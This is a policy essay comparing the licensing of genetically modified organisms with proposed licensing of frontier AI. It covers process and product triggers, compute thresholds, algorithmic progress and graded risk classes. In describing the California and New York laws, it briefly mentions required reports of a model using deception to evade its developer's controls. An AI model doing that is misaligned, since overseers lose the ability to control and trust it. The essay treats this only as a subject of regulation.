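# What the licensing of genetically modified organisms can teach the licensing of frontier AI

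## Gene technology regulation, AI licensing and how they came to be compared

Gene technology regulation is the body of law that controls work with genetically modified organisms (GMOs). In many countries a company needs official permission before it plants a modified crop outdoors, and in some a laboratory needs permission before it makes certain organisms. Since 2023 AI developers, researchers and legislators have proposed requiring similar permission for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few writers have compared the two. Some recommend gene technology regulation, particularly Australia's, as a template for AI, while at least one treats its history as a warning.

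### Organisms, models and licences

A GMO is an organism that someone has altered by gene technology, or one that inherited such an alteration. A cotton plant with an added bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to caterpillars is a GMO, and so are the plants that grow from its seed.

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training shapes how it answers and acts. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A company can deploy the model, or put it to use, internally for its own staff or externally for customers, who send requests to the company's servers and never receive the weights. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models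 are called open-weight models.

The two sets of activities correspond only roughly. Training a model resembles making an organism in a laboratory. Publishing the weights resembles releasing the organism outdoors, since in both cases the maker may be unable to recall it. A model offered through a company's servers is harder to classify, because the public uses it but the company keeps the weights and can switch the service off.

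Under a licensing rule, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, usually on conditions, and the authority can later withdraw its permission. Other legal duties let the activity go ahead without approval. Registration requires people to tell an authority who they are and what they are doing, disclosure requires them to publish or hand over information, and liability requires them to pay for harm once it has happened. A power to block an activity is closer to licensing, but the activity goes ahead if the authority does nothing. A slow or understaffed regulator therefore delays applicants under a licensing rule, but leaves the public less protected under a blocking power.

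### From Asilomar to the Gene Technology Act

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In 1974 some leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 the field met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume. According to a Farm Foundation history (2019), the 150 participants included scientists from 13 countries, lawyers, government officials and journalists, and the scientists hoped to govern themselves. The participants agreed that the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment, a principle that gene regulators still follow.

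In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned that principle into guidelines that bound the institutions it funded. The Farm Foundation recounts that the NIH relaxed them repeatedly between 1976 and 1981 because laboratory experience had shown no unexpected or unique risks. But that experience provided little evidence about what would happen outdoors. When the first recombinant animals and plants appeared between 1981 and 1983, regulators had to ask how to assess organisms in fields and in large-scale manufacturing, and whether they needed new laws to do so.

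Australia was late to legislate on gene technology. Committees of scientists had overseen work in the field since the 1970s, and from 1987 a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee reviewed proposals and gave advice. Institutions followed the advice voluntarily, since the committee had no statutory basis and could not punish anyone who ignored it. The federal government proposed a statute in June 2000, and the Gene Technology Act 2000 came into force on 21 June 2001. According to Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), a comparison of gene and AI law, the drafters chose broad definitions so that changing technology would not make them obsolete. Uncertainty about the risks came up throughout the debate on the bill, often together with the precautionary principle, which calls for caution where scientific certainty is missing. Yusoff considers the principle implicit in the Act,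 which never names it but includes a version of its usual wording in section 4.

The Act created the office of Gene Technology Regulator (here "the Regulator"), an official who decides on licences with the support of an agency, the OGTR. The Act controls "dealings" with GMOs, which include making, growing, importing, transporting and disposing of them, and prohibits any dealing outside the classes it authorises. The states and territories passed corresponding laws under an intergovernmental agreement, so that one scheme covers the country.

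Other jurisdictions divided the work differently.

| | Main rules | What brings an organism under them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Gene Technology Act 2000 | The use of gene technology to make it | One national official, the Regulator |
| European Union | Separate laws for contained use, for release, and for food and feed | Mostly the use of genetic modification to make it | National authorities for laboratory work and field trials; EU institutions, with a vote of member states, for sale |
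| United States | Older statutes on plant pests, pesticides, food and drugs; NIH guidelines for laboratories | Mostly the traits and intended use of the product | Three federal agencies, according to the product |
| Canada | General laws on seeds, feed, food and the environment | A novel trait, whatever method produced it | The food inspection agency and the health and environment departments |

Australia is the most useful of the four to compare with AI licensing because a single official licenses specific activities, both in the laboratory and outdoors, under an Act written specifically for gene technology.

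### From proposed licences to disclosure laws

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences.

Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea at length in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to govern because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and capabilities spread quickly once they exist. They called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and for some way to ensure compliance. The options for ensuring compliance included licensing the development and deployment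 of frontier models and giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers.

Legislatures took up standards and reporting but mostly left out licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing as belonging to a political moment that has passed. It finds an emerging consensus on a milder approach, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will assess and manage severe risks. In California, this shift followed a fight over SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills, then still pending, gave more weight to transparency and less to liability.

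The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law in force. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a limit called a compute threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion. The Commission can demand information and, as a last resort, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but it does not approve models before they enter the market.

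California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws define catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or property damage that a single incident could cause. Both also require developers to report cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

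None of the three states requires a developer to obtain permission. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. How much these laws achieve will depend on the officials who carry them out, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the choices California is now making will have consequences well beyond the state.

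The US federal executive has meanwhile moved closer to a licence without any statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it a month later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September the administration announced a further order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles,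 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

By mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The framework was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. The label is fair if companies will not in practice release a model until the government is satisfied. Even then, the arrangement would lack much of what makes a statutory licence workable for applicants and open to challenge by others, starting with published criteria.

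### The three bills in Congress

Three congressional proposals would give federal control a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December 2026. They found that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on whether a developer must wait for approval.

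The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as formalising what the administration already does. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing. Australian gene technology law applies at an earlier stage than release, and requires a licence for some work that never leaves the laboratory.

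The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power to block is formally different from a licence, but the difference might be small in practice because the standards would be binding and the testing compulsory. The Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They rate the proposal the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, since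 most of its measures would wait 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026 (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, that version includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment and gives the federal framework precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place, sets no binding federal safety standards and requires no prior approval.

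None of the three is law. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Eleven earlier AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

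### Who drew the comparison

AI researchers borrowed from the history of genetics well before anyone drafted an AI licensing bill. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar and issued the Asilomar AI Principles. It followed the model of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetics, where scientists agreed on norms among themselves before there was a statute or a regulator.

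Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* (2019) covers the regulation that came afterwards. The abstract describes a long-awaited technology in terms that could also fit AI: it was built on American public research money and private investment, most scientists and policy elites consider it safe, and some commentators fear it could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. Grotto's parallel concerns the politics of a technology more than how a licence works. Expert confidence and public alarm can coexist for a long time, and governments have to make rules amid both.

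According to *Go Mobilize*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, protests in Europe brought about a de facto moratorium on GMOs in the late 1990s, even though there had been no clear "warning shots", or accidents that would have vindicated the alarm. The study looks for lessons in that episode for people campaigning for a pause in AI. Anyone who thinks Europe lost a safe and useful technology will see the same events as a reason to keep AI policy from going the same way.

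Two legal scholars at the University of Western Australia, Powles and Yusoff (2024), make the case for copying the gene rules in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*. They wrote while the Australian government was consulting on "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, and objected that the plan would let developers judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. In their account, the Gene Technology Regulator succeeded for three reasons. Its only mission is to protect people and the environment, with no duty to promote the industry. Expert committees inform its risk assessments and shield them from lobbying. It also consults the public extensively before a release.

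Powles and Yusoff also answer the complaint that AI is already "out of the bag" and too widespread to control. They reply that the methods of molecular biology are widespread too, and the Regulator still oversees their use while moving some dealings into exempt or low-risk categories. This reply works for techniques but is weaker for a finished model, which anyone with the weights can copy exactly at almost no cost. Their statement that every dealing must be approved is too strong, since much routine laboratory work needs no licence. They conclude that regulating a technology until it has a record of harmless use saves innovation rather than stopping it, but their opinion article is too short to prove this, and plant scientists and economists have disputed it for years.

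Yusoff's 2025 article makes the argument at greater length by comparing the Gene Technology Act with the EU's AI Act. It describes the Australian law as precautionary and granular, with a central body that assesses risk on evidence, includes the public in the process, and never weighs an organism's economic benefit. The European law, by contrast, leaves much of the risk management for high-risk systems to the companies that provide them. Yusoff also values that the Australian scheme assigns political concerns, scientific advice and ethical questions to separate bodies. The article recommends that Australia learn from how the EU understands AI technologies and add the structural protections of its own gene law.

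The article is mainly about AI in health, such as tools that diagnose disease, predict readmission to hospital or price health insurance. Its conclusions need further argument before they apply to frontier AI. An assessor can ask what happens when a readmission tool is wrong, because the tool has one purpose and a known group of patients. This is harder with a frontier model, which has no fixed list of uses and whose developer may not know everything it can do.

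Australia has not taken the advice. The proposals of September 2024 pointed towards a general AI statute with mandatory guardrails, but the National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped that approach in favour of existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and medical devices, and the regulators who already enforce them. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute, which is to test models and advise those regulators but has no power to license a model or forbid its release.

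## What brings an activity under the licence requirement

A licensing law needs a trigger, which is a fact about an activity that makes permission compulsory. A process trigger depends on how someone made a thing, while a product trigger depends on what the thing is or can do. The choice between them determines how many people have to apply and whether they can tell before they start that they need a licence.

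### Regulating the method or the trait

Australia uses a process trigger. As Yusoff sets out, the Act defines gene technology as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material". Read literally, this would cover much ordinary plant breeding, so the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2001) exclude some techniques, including mutation by radiation or chemicals, the fusion of plant cells, and in vitro fertilisation. A breeder therefore needs no gene technology licence to soak seeds in a mutagenic chemical, which changes many genes at random, but comes under the Act when inserting a single well-understood gene.

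The European Union's 2001 directive on releasing GMOs similarly covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. It too exempts the older methods of causing mutations.

The argument for a process trigger is that nobody has to predict which traits will turn out to be harmful. The October 2018 report of the Third Review of the Australian scheme supported keeping the process trigger for similar reasons. According to Yusoff, policymakers and scholars regard the trigger as preventive and predictable, and so suited to a fast-moving technology whose risks are hard to specify. It is predictable because scientists know before an experiment whether they will use gene technology, even if they do not know what the organism will be like. The trigger also lets the law cover laboratory work, where the organism may not exist yet.

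In Canada, whether a plant needs authorisation depends on its traits. The seed rules require authorisation before anyone releases a "plant with novel traits", roughly a plant with a trait that is new to the cultivated populations of its species in Canada and could affect the environment. A herbicide-tolerant crop bred using a chemical mutagen can need the same authorisation as one with an inserted gene, and guidance from 2023 confirmed that gene-edited plants face the same test. The reasoning is that any harm would come from the plant itself, so identical plants pose the same risk however they were made.

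Under this system a developer has to judge whether a trait is new enough to count, and permission is required even of some conventional breeders, who would fall outside the Australian Regulator's remit. The industry association CropLife Australia raised the same difficulty about novelty in its *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026). It complained that draft Australian rules relied on the term without defining it, which left applicants dependent on officials' discretion. CropLife represents companies that sell these products and wants lighter regulation of gene editing, but its point about vague terms applies to any product trigger, including one for AI.

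### Edits that leave no foreign DNA

For its first decade or so, the Australian process trigger gave few problems of definition, since most GMOs carried a gene from another species that a laboratory could find. Gene editing made definition harder. In its most common form, called SDN-1, researchers introduce a protein called a site-directed nuclease, which cuts the DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, often adding or losing a few nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. Researchers can also supply a DNA template for the cell to copy, either to make a small specified change (SDN-2) or to insert a longer sequence (SDN-3).

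An SDN-1 gene edit can leave no foreign DNA in a plant, and the same change could have arisen by natural mutation. This makes a process trigger harder to justify, because a plant with the same change needs no licence if the change arose naturally. It also makes the trigger harder to enforce, because an inspector who tests the edited plant and the natural one may find no difference between them.

Australia responded in 2019 by excluding SDN-1. Under the regulations, an organism is not a GMO if a nuclease cut its DNA and the cell repaired the break without an added template. An organism edited with a template remains a GMO, even if the edit is a single-nucleotide change identical to one made by an unguided repair. This narrows the process trigger, but an organism's status still depends on how it was changed. The exclusion was still in the official compilation of February 2025.

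The Australian Government's regulations also do not count organisms as GMOs if they have lost the modification, or if they are descendants that inherited none of the modified traits. Amendments in 2025 changed several of these rules, so that some existing organisms could immediately stop being GMOs. Certain microorganisms could instead become GMOs, and the government allowed 12 months before that change took effect. An AI regulator who lowers a compute threshold would need a similar transition period, because the change could bring models already in use under the law.

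CropLife wants Australia to go further and exclude any edited organism that conventional breeding could have produced and that contains no "novel DNA". It would use the definition in the food standards code that Australia shares with New Zealand: inserted DNA that comes from a species never crossed with the organism, was rearranged before insertion, or matches no existing species. The government was still consulting on new regulations in February 2026. By CropLife's count, the reform had by then taken eight and a half years and nine public consultations.

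### Europe's numerical test

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Case C-528/16 that the exemption for mutation methods in the 2001 GMO directive did not cover methods that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the directive was adopted. The EU therefore initially required full GMO authorisation for an edited plant with one small deletion, but not for a plant grown from irradiated seed with many unknown mutations.

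Eight years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) changed that outcome for plants. Its preamble cites a 2021 Commission study that found the existing law unfit for plants made with these techniques. It also cites a report by European GMO laboratories, which found that no analytical method can distinguish products with identical DNA. The regulation covers plants edited at targeted places in their DNA and plants given genetic material from species that breeders could already cross them with. Plants with genes from other species, and all animals and microorganisms, remain under the older rules.

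The regulation then divides the edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, and the regulation frees them from GMO law. For targeted edits the limits are:

- each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, though a deletion may be of any length;
- each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes;
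- the whole plant may carry at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, so that species with more sets are allowed more changes.

All other edited plants belong to category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Category 2 also includes any edited plant whose intended traits include herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide, however small the edit. National or EU authorities must verify a developer's claim that a plant is category 1 before the plant is released or sold. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the developer must submit scientific evidence linking the genetic changes to the intended trait. Category 1 seed is labelled, and organic farmers may not use it.

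Under the EU's reform of its rules on new GMO techniques for plants, the technique used still determines who has to approach an authority, and the plant's final genetics are tested only after that. EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* is therefore only partly right to describe the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics instead of how they are made. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds whatever the breeding method, yet a conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance stays outside this law.

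Critics doubt that the numerical limits track risk. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, argue that the equivalence criteria are not adequate by themselves. Robinson helps run GMWatch, which campaigns against GMOs, but the problem is real. A change to one nucleotide can disable a gene, while twenty changes elsewhere may have no noticeable effect. The limits measure how much a plant's DNA has changed, which officials can check, but not how much the plant itself has changed.

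According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how to verify category 1 status, and it began collecting evidence for them in August 2026.

### The American rule that a court struck down

The main US rule for modified plants began as something close to a process trigger, despite the country's reputation for regulating products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the history. From 1987, the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) treated a modified plant as a potential plant pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. Most developers did, because the usual way of carrying a gene into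 a plant relied on material from such an organism. The rule therefore covered most modified plants for a reason that had little to do with their traits, and a plant made without pest material could fall outside it.

APHIS began trying to replace the rule in 2004. It withdrew a 2008 proposal after receiving more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew another in 2017. The rule it adopted in May 2020 was based on the plant's trait and the biochemical mechanism behind it. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, much as the EU has now done. It also exempted combinations of plant, trait and mechanism that APHIS had already found to pose no pest risk.

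Farming, food-safety and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 the court set the rule aside. Part of the dispute concerned weeds. In 2017 APHIS had written that looking only at plant-pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks", yet the final rule did not use the agency's separate powers over noxious weeds. According to *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the court also found that APHIS had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the conventional-breeding exemption. This finding concerns the agency's reasoning and does not establish that the exempted plants were dangerous or that such an exemption could never be lawful.

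The older system is now back. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, its procedures restarted in stages, from permits in January 2025 to petitions in March. A petition asks APHIS to release a plant from regulation based on data about its pest risk. Companies are filing petitions again, and Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, reports one that the agency announced on 9 November 2026. The judgment did not apply retroactively, so at least 99 plants that had been exempted under the 2020 rule kept their status. A similar plant developed today may face requirements that those plants did not.

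### Compute as a process trigger for AI

A compute threshold, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations or California's 10<sup>26</sup>, is a process trigger because it depends on how much computation went into training. A dangerous-capability test is a product trigger, since it depends on what the model can do. Testers might check, for example, whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a protected network on its own, and legal duties would follow if it can.

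The case for compute resembles the Australian case for regulating gene technology as a process. Developers have to reserve chips and money well ahead, so they know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would need:

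6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

That is just above California's threshold. A university group using a ten-thousandth of that amount can tell at once that the law does not apply to it. Nobody has to agree beforehand on a list of dangerous capabilities or how to test for them.

Unlike the Australian definition, a compute threshold depends on quantity. The Australian definition covers any technique, so an organism does not escape it when the technique becomes cheaper. A model just below a compute threshold does escape, though it will be about as capable as one just above. In this respect the threshold is closer to the EU's limit of 20 nucleotides. Officials can check both numbers, but neither measures the risk it stands in for. The plant limit is at least tied to the changes that conventional breeding produces. The compute thresholds have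 no such outside reference and roughly reflect how much compute the largest models used, or were about to use, when officials chose the figures.

### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, training methods and data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out gains from the further training that shapes a model's answers, and from giving a model tools or more time to reason. The rate could also have changed since 2023.

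If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement halves every *h* months, the requirement reaches a threshold *T* after

*t* = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* / *T*) months.

Suppose a developer finishes the model in the example above, which used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in early December 2026. If the compute needed to match its capability halves every eight months, that compute will fall to California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.5) = 4.7 months. It will fall to the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(15) = 31 months.

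| Halving time | Capability falls below 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Capability falls below 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | March 2027 | July 2028 |
| 8 months | April 2027 | July 2029 |
| 14 months | August 2027 | June 2031 |

At any of these rates, a developer using the best current methods could match the model before the end of 2027 while staying below California's threshold. Developers who do not know those methods would take longer. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, could bring the dates forward.

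How much this matters depends on the purpose of the licence. If the aim is to have an assessor examine each year's most capable models, because their risks are the least understood, a fixed threshold works for a long time. Its main fault will be that it covers too many models as chips become cheaper and more developers pass it. If the aim is to control a particular capability, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold stops working on roughly the schedule in the table. With gene editing, regulators had the opposite problem, because their trigger still covered organisms that many of them no longer considered a special risk.

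If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, California would have to cut its threshold to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, within two years to keep catching the same capability. An agency could make such changes by regulation, but APHIS took 16 years to change the trigger in the American plant rule, and then lost in court because of its reasoning. A legislature could avoid some of this by writing a schedule of reductions into the statute, with a power to depart from it when the evidence on algorithmic progress changes. Each reduction would bring in more developers, including some with far less money than today's leading companies, which is a reason to keep the first step of the process inexpensive.

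### Compute first, capability second

Because both triggers have weaknesses, it may be better to combine them. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to undergo assessment, and their obligations would then depend on what the models can do. The EU's AI Act already partly takes this approach. A provider can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. The new plant regulation is structured similarly.

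If size determines which models are assessed, a large but harmless model, perhaps one that only forecasts weather, goes through an unnecessary assessment. A small but dangerous model goes unassessed unless officials learn about it in some other way and have the power to call it in. The second mistake is much more serious, which favours a low threshold followed by a quick check that releases most models.

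A quick check needs something to compare the model with. For plants, the EU uses conventional breeding. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be models that a regulator has already assessed or that have been widely used without serious harm. For organisms, CropLife similarly proposes replacing novelty with "familiarity", meaning prior risk assessment and regulatory experience. The idea would transfer to AI if models were compared with a fixed baseline that the regulator moved only deliberately. If each model only had to resemble the one before it, a long series of small steps could lead to a very capable model without any step prompting a full assessment.

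A more serious objection is that capability is known only after training. A licence to train cannot depend on tests of a model that does not yet exist. By the time testers have results, the developer holds the weights, an intruder could steal them, and the developer's own staff may be using the model.

Gene regulators deal with a milder version of this problem. Australia's regulations require the Regulator to consider the "expected effect" of a modification that has not yet been made. This is often feasible because scientists have sequenced the gene and know what it does in the organism it came from. AI developers have less to go on. They can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but as Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer's previous model is probably the best guide to its next one, but it is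 a poor guide when the training method is new.

The objection rules out capability as the only trigger for a training licence. It is much weaker against the combined design, because capability tests can be spread over time. A developer planning to exceed the threshold would notify the regulator and submit a forecast based on earlier models. Testers would examine saved versions of the model at agreed points, for instance each time the total computation had doubled, and a worrying result would lead to stricter security or a halt. A full assessment would take place before the developer's staff began using the model, and again after any major round of further training. This would be a burden, and interim versions of a model may not show everything the finished one can do.

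Even good testing would give an AI regulator weaker evidence than a regulator of genetically modified organisms can get. When a plant breeder says that an inserted gene is no longer present, a laboratory can sequence the plant to check. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and confirm that a capability is absent. Testers can report only that they tried to elicit the capability and failed, so the result depends on how hard they tried and how well they knew the model.

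## Licensing activities by level of risk

The Australian Act regulates "dealings" with GMOs, so how much permission someone needs depends on what they plan to do with the organism. Dealing with a GMO means making, breeding, propagating, growing, importing or transporting it, experimenting with it, disposing of it, or using it to manufacture something else. Possessing, supplying or using a GMO counts only when it is part of one of those activities. A university can usually grow modified wheat in a certified glasshouse without a licence, but needs one to plant it in a field.

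The Act prohibits every dealing unless it is exempt, is a notifiable low-risk dealing, is listed on the GMO Register, is covered by an emergency determination, or is licensed. OGTR's *Types of GMO dealings* divides licences into those for contained work, for release into the environment, and for people who acquired a GMO by accident. The numbers below come from OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

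| Class | Who decides | Number at 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt dealing | The organisation, generally with its biosafety committee | Nobody records them |
| Notifiable low-risk dealing | The biosafety committee | 3,077 |
| Contained-work licence | The Regulator | 172 |
| Release licence | The Regulator | 66 |
| GMO Register | The Regulator, in an instrument tabled in Parliament | Latest entry is number 003 |
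| Emergency determination | The minister, on the Regulator's advice | None |
| Inadvertent-dealing licence | The Regulator | 2 issued during the year |

### How each class works

Exempt dealings pose a very low risk and cannot involve release into the environment. Work is exempt only while it meets the criteria listed in the regulations. An institutional biosafety committee, which classifies and checks an organisation's GMO work, generally confirms that a project meets them. A project can lose its exemption by scaling up, since for many common laboratory organisms the limit is 25 litres of culture in each vessel.

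The committee must assess a notifiable low-risk dealing before it starts, and the work must take place in a facility that the Regulator has certified or approved, usually at one of the two lower grades of containment. The authorisation lasts for up to five years, after which the committee must reassess the work. The organisation must report the dealing by 30 September after the financial year in which the committee assessed it. Australia's financial year ends in June, so the Regulator may not learn of a project until almost 15 months after the committee cleared it.

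Contained work that fits neither of these classes needs a licence from the Regulator. It often involves disease-causing organisms, or genes that produce toxins or cause cancer. The licences OGTR lists for 2024–25 include one for research on malaria parasites and one for a study of inherited prion disease in mice.

A clinical trial can count as contained work, with the participant as the container. Of the 32 contained-work licences that the Regulator issued that year, 15 were for clinical trials. A trial of a modified virus needs a release licence if participants can shed, excrete or transmit the virus, and a contained-work licence if they cannot. The Regulator defines a dealing as either contained work or a release, although Yusoff describes contained work as a form of release.

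A release licence covers dealings outside containment, either in a trial (officially a "limited and controlled" release) or commercially. A trial licence restricts the trial's size, location and duration, among other things, and requires measures to stop the organism from spreading or persisting. Commercial releases have no such built-in limits, though the Regulator can still impose conditions. During 2024–25, 38 licences for trials and 30 for commercial release were in force. The Regulator issued 12 new ones, all for trials except one for a puppy vaccine. A company whose trial succeeds has to apply again before it can sell the organism.

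The remaining classes deal with unusual situations. In an emergency, the minister can authorise a dealing for up to six months and can extend that period. Someone who unknowingly acquires a GMO needs permission even to destroy it, so the Regulator can grant a temporary licence of up to 12 months for safe disposal. The two such licences in 2024–25 covered anyone who had inadvertently acquired modified maize or soybeans.

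The Regulator therefore approves far fewer dealings individually than Powles and Yusoff suggested. Active notifiable dealings outnumbered current contained-work and release licences by about 13 to 1, even without counting exempt work. The ratio understates how much the Regulator decides, because a notifiable dealing is typically one research project, while a single commercial licence can cover a crop across much of the country. The Regulator also certifies the buildings where most low-risk work takes place.

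Other jurisdictions grade contained work similarly. The European Union's 2009 directive on contained use has four risk classes and requires an authority's prior consent for the highest two. New Zealand based large parts of its Gene Technology Bill 2024 on the Australian legislation, according to OGTR.

### How the rules relax with experience

The Regulator can place a dealing on the GMO Register if it has previously been under licence, poses minimal risk, and is safe for anyone to carry out without a licence holder's oversight. In 2024–25 the Regulator added dealings with a canola that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. The canola had been under a commercial licence for more than 20 years and was the first large-scale farm crop on the Register.

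Twenty years is a long time to keep a licence on a crop that the Regulator considers to pose minimal risk. Scientific doubt cannot explain all of the delay, since the official review of the scheme in 2018 recommended making more use of the Register. The delay did mean the decision rested on a long record of the same modification in the same species.

No AI model is likely to build up a record like that. Developers often change their models and replace them within months, so customers will have abandoned a model long before it has been used for 20 years. An AI regulator would instead have to relax the rules for a whole class of models, such as those below a fixed level of capability, based on evidence from earlier models in the class. This is riskier than registering one type of canola, because the next model in the class may differ from the earlier ones in ways the tests do not measure.

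Australia is moving towards relaxing its rules by class. A consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026), sets out a system that sorts dealings more directly by risk. A licence would remain the default. Exempt dealings would become "non-notifiable", and most of today's notifiable dealings would keep a similar status. The system would also add a new authorisation called a permit.

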